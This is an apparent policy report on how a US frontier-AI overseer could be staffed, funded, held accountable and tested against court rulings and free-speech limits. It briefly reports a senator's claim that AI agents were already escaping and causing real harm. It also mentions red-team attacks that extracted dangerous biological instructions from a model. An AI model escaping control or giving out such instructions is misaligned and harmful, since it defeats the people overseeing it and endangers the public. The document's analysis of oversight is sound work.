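Londono, at the Cato Institute, argues for one national rule because a patchwork of rules proved "self-defeating" for other digital technologies. Data privacy is an example, as about 20 states have passed broad privacy laws and Congress has passed none. Another argument is that state rules could be undemocratic. Developers offer the same frontier model in every state and are unlikely to build separate versions for California and Texas. If California required changes to the model, Texans would probably get them too, although they have no vote in California.

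Defenders of state authority can point out that states have acted while Congress has not. A state can also step in when a federal overseer is understaffed or has been ordered not to act. Suppose that, in the disputed case, the federal overseer cleared the model but California's officials found the biologists more convincing. If federal law set only a minimum standard, California could use the emergency shutdown power its officials proposed in November, provided the legislature enacts it. Under a single national rule, the state could object but not order a shutdown.

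The argument for uniformity is strongest for decisions about whether a model may be released, because 50 separate approvals would be unworkable and some of the evidence may be classified. It is much weaker for reporting and disclosure, because a company can send the same incident report to several governments, and Congress could require them all to accept one form.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal one that might not survive in court. If judges struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause in place, developers would have no frontier safety law to follow. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule takes effect, and by restoring the state law if a court strikes that rule down.

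## Who would work for the overseer, and who would pay for it?

Under any of these designs, the overseer would have to recruit people who can break into a computer network, judge a virology experiment or write an order that survives an appeal. Many people with the technical skills already work for AI developers, often for several times a government salary.

### Which skills does the work need?

The EU's AI Office is already recruiting for this kind of work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises for technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals, and operations staff who keep track of deadlines and letters from companies. An overseer's tasks call for roughly these skills:

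| Task | Skills |
|---|---|
| Repeating a developer's tests and designing harder ones | Machine learning, statistics, software engineering |
| Judging whether a model helps with making a pathogen | Laboratory biology, often with a security clearance |
| Checking that tests are isolated and weights are protected | Cybersecurity, including experience of attacking systems |
| Comparing a company's records with its safety framework | Audit, and enough engineering to read the logs |
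| Issuing an order and defending it in court | Administrative law, investigation |
| Using intelligence about likely attackers | Security clearance |

Citizenship rules shrink the pool of candidates. NIST accepts only US citizens as research scientists at its testing centre, and the Commission's posts are open only to EU citizens. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* found that only 37% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States. Some of the others will have become citizens, but many can't apply. A citizenship requirement is hard to avoid for classified work, but it makes less sense for staff who read safety frameworks.

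### How large are the existing bodies?

The closest American equivalent to an overseer's technical staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most people still use the old abbreviation. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that a loan from a federal technology fund brings the total to about $15 million.

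Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's science department budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025), and the Treasury promised another £120 million in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). At the EU's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, Agence Europe reported in 2026.

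| Body | Staff | Money | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of the British institute's | About $15 million in 2026 | $27 million and 34 new posts, if Congress agrees |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million in 2025/26 | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus the extra £120 million |
| AI Office (EU) | 140 | Part of the Commission's budget | About 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows |

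New York's office under the RAISE Act is too new for a useful comparison, since it opened its registration portal only in November.

The difference in size seems to affect results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody published, though, because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* sets a target of eight published evaluations in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so four evaluations would not cover one model from each.

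The EU has had trouble filling senior posts. In 2025 the AI Office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its new recruits will start in 2027, after the Commission gained its enforcement powers and probably after it opens its first investigations. They will get one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in all, which is a weak offer to someone leaving a permanent job. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

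### Pay and computing power

NIST's budget request puts the salaries of CAISI's new scientists at $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington reached a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The pay gap is smaller for junior staff, but shares can be worth more than the salary.

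Matching more of that pay would cost relatively little. Salaries for all 34 new posts come to $4.9 million a year, so doubling them would add less than a fifth to the $27 million request. The pay limit is a bigger obstacle than the money. Britain works around its own limits by adding a technical allowance to civil service salaries, and in 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at up to £145,000.

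Some experts will accept lower pay to work in government. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety. Transformer reports that the centre is thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. But an agency that relies on public spirit will struggle to replace people when they leave.

Testers also need computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are struggling with its rising cost. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP's formula implies that less than $6 million of that would go to computing, which looks low if testers have to run each model on hard tasks for days.

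### Ways round the shortage

Congress could exempt the overseer from the normal pay scale, as it did for bank regulators in 1989 and the SEC in 2002. IFP notes that NIST can already pay senior scientists above the ordinary limit through special job categories. Higher pay is the simplest remedy, but the agency would still need the administration to approve each use of a special category and Congress to keep funding the salaries.

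Borrowed staff can arrive sooner. A federal programme lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and non-profit organisations, but not from companies. Other agencies can also lend their employees, sometimes without charge. But the lender can call them back, perhaps in the middle of an investigation.

An overseer can hire outside evaluators for particular jobs. The best evaluators usually work with developers too, and need their goodwill to get early access to models. The overseer also needs enough experts of its own to notice poor work.

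National laboratories have secure buildings, weapons scientists, and other resources that a new agency can't build up quickly. CAISI's testing task force already draws on more than ten agencies, including the departments of Defense and Energy and the National Institutes of Health, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone*. An overseer that relied on these institutions would have to wait behind their other work. Transformer adds that the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it isn't entirely neutral.

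AI tools may save the most labour. Evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem, and another model could do a first pass in minutes. But the best tools come from the companies under examination. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab isn't a regulator, but if an overseer accepted a gift on that scale, a company could threaten its work by letting the credits lapse. Paying the normal price would remove that threat, and checking each company with a rival's model or an open-weight one would reduce the risk of a model favouring its own maker.

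### Examiners with ties to developers

An examiner who used to work for a developer may still own its shares or have friends there, and one who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it. The field is so small that people are likely to move in both directions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* and has joined Anthropic, also co-led the state report that shaped SB 53.

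In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. With a published conflict-of-interest rule, Burns and the centre would at least have known beforehand whether he was eligible for the job.

The available rules have different weaknesses:

- **Recusal** keeps examiners off cases that involve a former employer. It works for a single model but not for a general standard, which affects every developer at once.
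- **A ban on holding shares** deals with that problem. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own investments. But leading developers have long been private companies, and their former staff can't always sell.
- **A waiting period** stops examiners from going straight to a company they have just inspected.
- **Rotation** moves examiners before they grow too close to one company, at the price of losing what they know about it.

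A case from banking shows why waiting periods exist. In 2002 the government's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington retired and took a job at the bank. Senate investigators later found that he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. Congress then made senior examiners wait one year before joining a bank they had recently supervised.

The evidence on whether job prospects make officials lenient is mixed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for banks when enforcement was heavy. The opposite would be more likely if banks were rewarding leniency, so they seem to have hired regulators for their knowledge of the rules. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent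 examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Patent examiners decide largely alone, while bank examiners work in teams, so it would be sensible to require at least two people to sign any finding about a model.

Waiting periods matter to the people they cover. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied a federal restriction that applies only above a certain salary. At agencies with broad regulatory powers, about a third of the officials near the threshold gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to stay under it. There is less evidence for rotating inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse even though the agency already limited how long they stayed at one plant.

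Strict rules on when examiners can join AI companies could leave the overseer with nobody to hire. A researcher's skills can become outdated in a year away from frontier AI, and there are only about half a dozen companies to go back to. The rules can also be more restrictive in combination. If examiners moved to a new company every year and couldn't join any company they had inspected in the past three years, they would be barred from half the industry.

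Paying people during the wait would help. If five scientists left CAISI in a year, paying each a salary of $169,279 for another 12 months would cost about $850,000. The salary wouldn't match what a developer would pay them, but the total is a small price for letting the agency recruit from industry at all. Lead examiners probably need the full set of restrictions, but an engineer who maintains the testing software doesn't.

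### Taxpayers or developers?

Who pays for the overseer and who sets its budget are separate choices. American nuclear operators pay nearly all the costs of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Congress decides the total every year. The agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and sets its own budget.

Annual appropriations keep an overseer financially independent of the companies, but they are slow and unpredictable. Congress approved CAISI's 2026 funding in January, more than three months into the fiscal year. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), work on a budget starts more than a year before it takes effect. The request for $27 million therefore predates Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models whose hacking abilities alarmed the government in the spring. Britain's four-year plan for its institute is steadier, and ministers could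 still add to it when the risks grew.

If AI companies pay fees for their own supervision, the funding can grow with the industry, and taxpayers don't have to subsidise the supervision of very rich companies. But the agency may start to treat the companies that pay it as customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could have switched to another regulator. The office was notoriously soft on the bank, which became the largest bank failure in American history.

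Six developers sharing an $84 million budget equally would each pay $14 million, or about 17% of it. A company with $500 million in revenue would be paying 2.8% of that revenue, and one with $65 billion about 0.02%. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer, but one or two companies might then supply most of the money. If Congress made the fee compulsory and didn't let them choose another overseer, those companies would have less power over the overseer than Washington Mutual had over its regulator.

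Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in 2008. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of their own over time.

Conditions attached to fees can matter as much as the fees themselves. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. It hired more reviewers and worked faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI overseer with 30 or 45 days to test each model could face the same pressure,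 so its income shouldn't depend on finishing on time.

Accounting again offers a model for funding a standards board like the one Gadinis proposes. The American accounting board used to rely partly on voluntary contributions. In 2002 Congress replaced them with a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company that disliked a new standard could no longer withhold its money. But Congress can still cut guaranteed funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from outside the annual budget, and a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half.

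### What the proposals provide

Representative Jay Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which is not far from IFP's estimate. The proposals before Congress range widely:

| Proposal | Source of money | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| President's 2027 budget | $27 million for CAISI | Covers one year |
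| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million for CAISI | Leaves the centre's powers and location to a study |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | Authorises the sum, but Congress would still have to appropriate it |
| EPIC Act | A foundation that takes gifts for NIST's work | Donors could include companies that CAISI tests |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The industry | Companies would pay for their own supervision |
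| Joint Commitment | Each company pays its own auditor | Creates no public body to fund |

The AI Security and Innovation Act includes $20 million for CAISI, which Transformer reports is the most that House budget rules currently allow. The Act would give CAISI a legal footing and let it do slightly more of what it does now, but the funding is well short of the $26 million that IFP thinks even a minimal version of the centre would need.

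Senator Mark Warner's board and Representative Lori Trahan's office would both be part of the Commerce Department, so they would compete for annual appropriations unless Congress gave them other funding. Trahan and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act can still add a higher pay limit and a compulsory fee, which would be harder to do once an office had opened with whatever staff it could get.

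## To whom would the overseer answer?

An overseer with good staff and steady funding can still approve a dangerous model, block a safe one or favour a company the president likes. Four groups could correct the overseer, each with different tools.

| Who | Main tools | What they can correct | What they can't easily correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| President or minister | Dismissing officials, giving directions | An idle or incompetent overseer, within days | Misuse that the president or minister ordered |
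| Legislature | Confirmation votes, budgets, hearings, new laws | A bad mandate, or years of neglect | A single urgent decision |
| Courts | Setting aside unlawful orders | An order that exceeds the law or lacks evidence | A failure to act |
| Public | Press, elections, comments on draft rules | Decisions that officials would be embarrassed to defend | Anything people never hear about |

The courts' weakness is a serious problem for safety. A developer can sue when the government stops its model, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should usually not review an agency's decision not to act. An overseer that fears losing in court therefore has a reason to be lenient. Congress could offset this by requiring the commerce secretary to decide within 14 days of a verifier's warning. If the secretary missed the deadline, a court could at least order a decision, though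 it could not dictate the outcome.

### The president's power to dismiss officials

For 90 years, Congress's standard way to distance a regulator from the White House was to put a board in charge, give its members fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Franklin Roosevelt had fired. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court, so its members didn't have to answer to the president.

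In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the same commission because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. They argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can't be responsible for those subordinates without the power to dismiss them. They concluded that the president must be able to dismiss at will any official who exercises executive power. The majority counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power.

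An AI board that set enforceable standards would be making binding rules, so a clause protecting its members from dismissal would almost certainly fail in court. That affects Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Safety Board, if its sponsors want it to be independent, and any commission on the old model. It changes little for Senator Bernie Sanders's department or Representative Lori Trahan's assistant secretary, since the president could always dismiss such officials.

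The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Congress could try housing an AI board at the Federal Reserve, but the tradition goes back to the first national banks and would be a poor argument for protecting the board's members.

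Members of a body that exercises no executive power may still be protected from removal. A board that wrote advisory standards, as Gadinis proposes, or one that investigated accidents and published its findings, would have the best chance of keeping that protection.

The ruling does not apply to state bodies. In California, for example, the governor chooses only two of the five members of the privacy agency's board. If Congress displaced state AI laws, it would also displace the overseers that are easiest to keep independent of the president.

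A good argument for presidential control is that voters can't dismiss a board, and when one person is in charge they know whom to blame. But they can only blame a president for decisions they hear about, and they vote for president only once every four years. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that set monetary policy should be exempt. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, describes the decision as an embrace of the "unitary executive theory", which lawyers in the Reagan administration developed and Chief Justice William Rehnquist rejected in 1988.

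The ruling may also affect the engineers and biologists who work for an overseer. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the Court named no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. If those protections fell, an official could dismiss a scientist for reporting an unwelcome test result.

### Making a board harder to steer

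The Congressional Research Service lists some tools that Congress keeps: Senate confirmation, procedural rules, quorums (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes.

Suppose an AI board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to stop a model. At least one member from the other party would have to agree, so the board could hardly punish a developer just for annoying the president. But the president could dismiss both members from the other party, and the remaining three could not stop even a dangerous model. It would be safer to require four votes only for longer orders and let any three members issue a single order of up to 14 days. A partisan majority could then do only limited damage, and a board reduced to three members could still respond to an emergency.

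In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without the protections against dismissal. Lawmakers writing an AI statute now know that the president will control any power they give an agency, so they have good reason to define that power tightly.

### Who decides what the statute means?

From 1984 until 2024, judges accepted the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case that began when a federal agency made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored them at sea. The fisheries statute provided for such payments in some fisheries but didn't mention herring. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, although they may consider an agency's view.

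An AI overseer could easily have the same dispute. If it sent resident examiners into a developer's offices and billed the company for them under a statute that mentioned only "inspections", a judge might well decide that it had no power to charge. Words such as "imminent" and "materially contribute" would cause similar trouble. The ruling threatens any agency with a vague statute and a fast-changing subject, including the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act and a new Cabinet department.

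Better drafting solves much of this. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term, so a statute could call a model dangerous if it meets criteria "that the Board sets by regulation". A judge would then check that the board had stayed within that authority and given good reasons. The decision also leaves in place the usual deference to agencies' findings of fact. Whether a model helped novices make a pathogen is mostly a question of fact, but whether that help counts as a "catastrophic risk" is partly a question of law.

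### Fines and juries

After a hearing before its own judge, the SEC, the markets regulator, fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the charge resembled fraud, which juries have decided for centuries, and because the fine was meant to punish.

Some charges against an AI developer would fit that description closely. Lying to the public about catastrophic risk looks like fraud, and a breach of the duty of care discussed in the Senate talks looks like negligence. Filing an incident report two days late has no common-law counterpart. A 1977 ruling on workplace safety, which *Jarkesy* did not overrule, lets agencies impose fines in their own proceedings for breaches of some entirely new duties.

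The decision threatens any federal body that both brings charges and sets fines, so Congress couldn't simply copy the European Commission's system, in which officials impose the fine and courts review it afterwards. The safest law would require the overseer to sue for fines in federal court but let it issue corrective and stop orders itself, since an order to fix a fault isn't a punishment. Jury trials would make fines slower, but fines were already a weak response to an urgent danger.

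### Limits on private overseers

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for all the others. Congress then had private boards propose coal prices for a public commission to approve, and in 1940 the Court accepted that arrangement. A private body can therefore help the government regulate, provided it remains subordinate to a public agency.

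FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, has been challenged in court under this rule. It tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred the expulsion until after that review, because Alpine might otherwise go out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue.

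A FINRA for AI could run into the same problem. If developers needed its approval to release a model, a refusal would cost them sales before the government had reviewed it. Congress could avoid this by suspending any refusal until a public agency confirmed it, and giving the agency perhaps ten days to decide.

The agency probably also needs power to change the private body's rules. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check that they were consistent with the statute. An appeals court struck the scheme down in November 2022. Six weeks later Congress let the commission rewrite the rules, and the same court then accepted that part of the scheme. An accounting-style standards board needs a similar safeguard, so a public agency should adopt each new edition of its standards. A law that bound developers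 in advance to whatever the board published would be easier to challenge in court.

These repairs have a price, because they bring the private body closer to officials whom the president can dismiss.

### Cruz's objection and the sponsors' case

Ted Cruz blocked the Warner bill on 29 September 2026, objecting that it would give the new board and the Commerce Department too much power, Roll Call reported. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and he warned against legislating hastily.

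Warner replied that the bill was as "pared down as possible" and that he had not met a senator from either party who thought Congress could leave the issue alone. His cosponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves voluntarily. He repeated the point in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), saying that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm. The third sponsor, Andy Kim, presented the bill as part of a broader effort to keep control of AI.

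The sponsors make a strong case against self-regulation, but it doesn't address Cruz's objection to concentrating power in the executive branch. *Slaughter* strengthens that objection because a president could quickly replace the whole board. Apart from federal judges, who have life tenure, few federal officials could now rule against the White House without risking their jobs.

Cruz's preference is an argument for amending the bill more than for blocking it. Judges only decide the cases that people bring them, so they can't write a testing standard, examine a model for 45 days or notice that a company has stopped keeping logs. Congress could give those jobs to the board and make it ask a judge before it blocks a release. Stan reported that Cruz's own talks had meanwhile produced a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. The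 two sides may be closer than they appeared in the exchange on the Senate floor.

### Could a judge decide in time?

In tests of the disputed model, the developer's automated attacks extracted dangerous instructions in 0.02% of attempts, and the outside biologists' attacks did so in 1.5%. If the government went to court on 1 June, a judge could issue a temporary restraining order that day. The order would normally last 14 days, and the judge could extend it for another 14, to 29 June. In those four weeks the judge could read statements from both sides' experts and decide whether to keep the model off the market for longer. A full trial could easily take two years.

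A judge could decide this dispute in four weeks only if the standard were well written. Neither team made a mistake, so the judge wouldn't have to choose between their numbers. If the standard required testing by attackers with laboratory training and set a limit of 0.5%, the government would win quickly. If it only banned "unreasonable" risk, a judge with only a school-level education in biology would in effect be making national safety policy.

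Expert panels would help most when the standard is unclear. When companies contest a nuclear licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually appoints a panel of one lawyer and two technical specialists. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has economists and business people sit with a lawyer as chair. But panel members in a federal agency may now be as easy to dismiss as anyone else there, and most AI experts have ties to a developer. Ordinary judges can appoint an expert adviser, which would be simpler than setting up a new panel.

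The closest model for a special court is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The chief justice picks its 11 members from sitting federal judges. They can see classified evidence, act within hours and consult outside advisers, including technical experts. The court's main weakness is that it usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to watch a former Trump campaign adviser, and the court had approved every application.

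An AI court would therefore need to hear the developer too. With only half a dozen frontier developers, it might get two or three cases a year, so its judges could continue their usual work. Sitting judges would also be a safer choice than a separate body like the Tax Court, because *Slaughter* left open whether the president may dismiss the judges of such courts.

### Capture by industry and capture by politicians

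A captured regulator serves someone other than the public. The coalition behind the September letter to the Senate, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, fears that AI companies will set their own rules, while Cruz fears giving officials too much power.

Companies rarely need bribes to capture a regulator, because officials may come to depend on a company's staff to tell them what is safe. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI overseer that relied on developers' own test results could be captured the same way, and its best protection is to have its own testers.

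Politicians can begin to capture an overseer with a single request. In 1972 President Richard Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the tax service a list of the president's opponents to investigate. The official refused, but another might not have. Congress later made it a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask the tax service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general.

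An AI law could copy both rules for requests about a particular model. After *Slaughter*, an administration might argue that Congress can't stop a president from directing a subordinate. A duty to record the request would be easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work.

Some safeguards reduce one kind of capture and increase the other:

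| Safeguard | Effect on capture by industry | Effect on capture by politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Funding from company fees | Worse, if companies can bargain over the fees | Better |
| Direct control by a minister | Better, if voters want strict rules | Worse |
| Waiting period before officials join a developer | Better | None |
| Recording White House requests about a model | Little | Better |
| Publishing decisions with reasons | Better | Better |

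### Reports, reasons and secrets

The June 2026 settlement over Anthropic's models left outsiders very little to check. The Commerce Department and the company negotiated for 18 days out of public view, according to the August letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. When officials get what they want through discussions, there may be no order for a court to review or decision for Congress to read.

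The senators asked for published criteria, a way for companies to present evidence and appeal, and an explanation of how officials record the changes they ask a company to make, including informal requests. They wanted an answer within 30 days, but all five were Democrats in a Republican Senate, so they could not compel one. A statute could require the same information every six months, whichever party was in the majority.

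Published reasons would be more useful than totals. For each case, the overseer could state which rule it applied, what kind of evidence it had, how members voted and why. It should do the same when it decides not to act, because nobody is likely to challenge that decision.

Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. The senators' solution was an unclassified answer with a classified annex. For a decision about a model, three versions might work better: a public summary, a fuller one for the developer, and the complete file for a judge and the relevant congressional committees. A federal appeals court required something similar in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), when it held that a Chinese-owned company that had to give up wind farms near a US Navy site should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to reply.

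An overseer will often have no need to keep a flaw secret from the developer, since the flaw is in the developer's own product. It can usually tell the public after a delay. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and an overseer could do the same. It could also report that a safeguard failed without revealing the developer's trade secrets.

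Officials can use secrecy to hide their mistakes, so somebody with a security clearance has to check them. Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from inside and report to both the agency's head and Congress, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control, because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. The FRONTIER Act already requires that office to report on the independence of verifiers, and Congress could extend those reports to the overseer's own decisions.

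The overseer's staff need protection too. An examiner whose manager hides a bad test result can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, but Trump dismissed its head in 2025. Congress could let examiners take their case to a federal court if it is still undecided after 180 days, a right that employees of listed companies have had since 2002. For classified matters, they could report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

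### Expiry dates

Congress may be unable to act on a damning report. Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill that took power from an agency the president controls. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the agency's power has an expiry date, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

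Having to renew a power also gives Congress a chance to bargain. When one of the main foreign surveillance powers was about to expire in 2024, Congress renewed it for two years and tightened the limits on FBI searches.

But useful safety rules can expire by accident. Since 2007 the federal government had inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the inspectors' authority lapsed. Warner's bill failed in the Senate in the same way, so the sponsors have reason to worry about an expiry date for their whole law.

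Congress could set an expiry date only for the powers that are easiest to abuse, such as stopping a model, and make the duties to report incidents and keep logs permanent. The House draft of June 2026 would instead have ended its limits on state laws after three years, Roll Call reported. States could then have acted again if the federal rules proved weak. A single automatic six-month extension of the power to stop a model would protect the public if Congress missed the renewal vote, and would still force Congress to decide.

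## Is the output of an AI system protected speech?

A developer can challenge a safety rule by arguing that the overseer exceeded its powers or lacked evidence. It can also argue that the rule violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment limits governments, not private companies, so a developer may choose which questions its own model refuses, but a law that ordered those refusals might be unconstitutional.

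Judges usually analyze a free-speech claim in four steps. They ask whether the rule affects speech at all, whose speech it is, how strictly to review the rule, and whether the rule passes that review.

### How strictly would a court examine the rule?

The answer depends largely on whether the rule is content-based, meaning it applies because of what somebody says. A ban on chatbots discussing elections is content-based. A ban on apps sending children notifications after midnight is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the notifications say. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests for speech in the table below. The last row covers rules that don't affect speech.

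| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules and most rules on commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, and a rule that advances it without going much further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
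| Rational basis | Conduct that isn't speech | A legitimate aim, and a rational way of pursuing it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and almost always survive rational-basis review, so the judge's choice of test often strongly influences the outcome.

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let two newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome that presumption. Punishing a publisher afterwards is easier to defend because the public has already seen what the government objects to.

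### Whose speech would it be?

The model itself has no rights. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to consider whether a city had infringed the free speech of Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The people whose free speech rights might protect the output are the developer, the user who writes with the model, and the person who reads what it produces.

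The developer's best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could remove posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a company choosing which posts to carry is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. A developer makes similar choices when it trains a model to be blunt or to refuse racist jokes. But an editor can read a post before deciding whether to carry it, whereas nobody at the developer has read the answer a chatbot is about to give. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion, asking whether a human being would have made the expressive choice if a platform simply told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content.

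**The user** may be writing a campaign leaflet or a novel with the model's help. The Constitution protects such writing, and a government can't get around that protection by targeting the tools used to produce it. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

Listeners have a right to receive information, even from a source with no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any.

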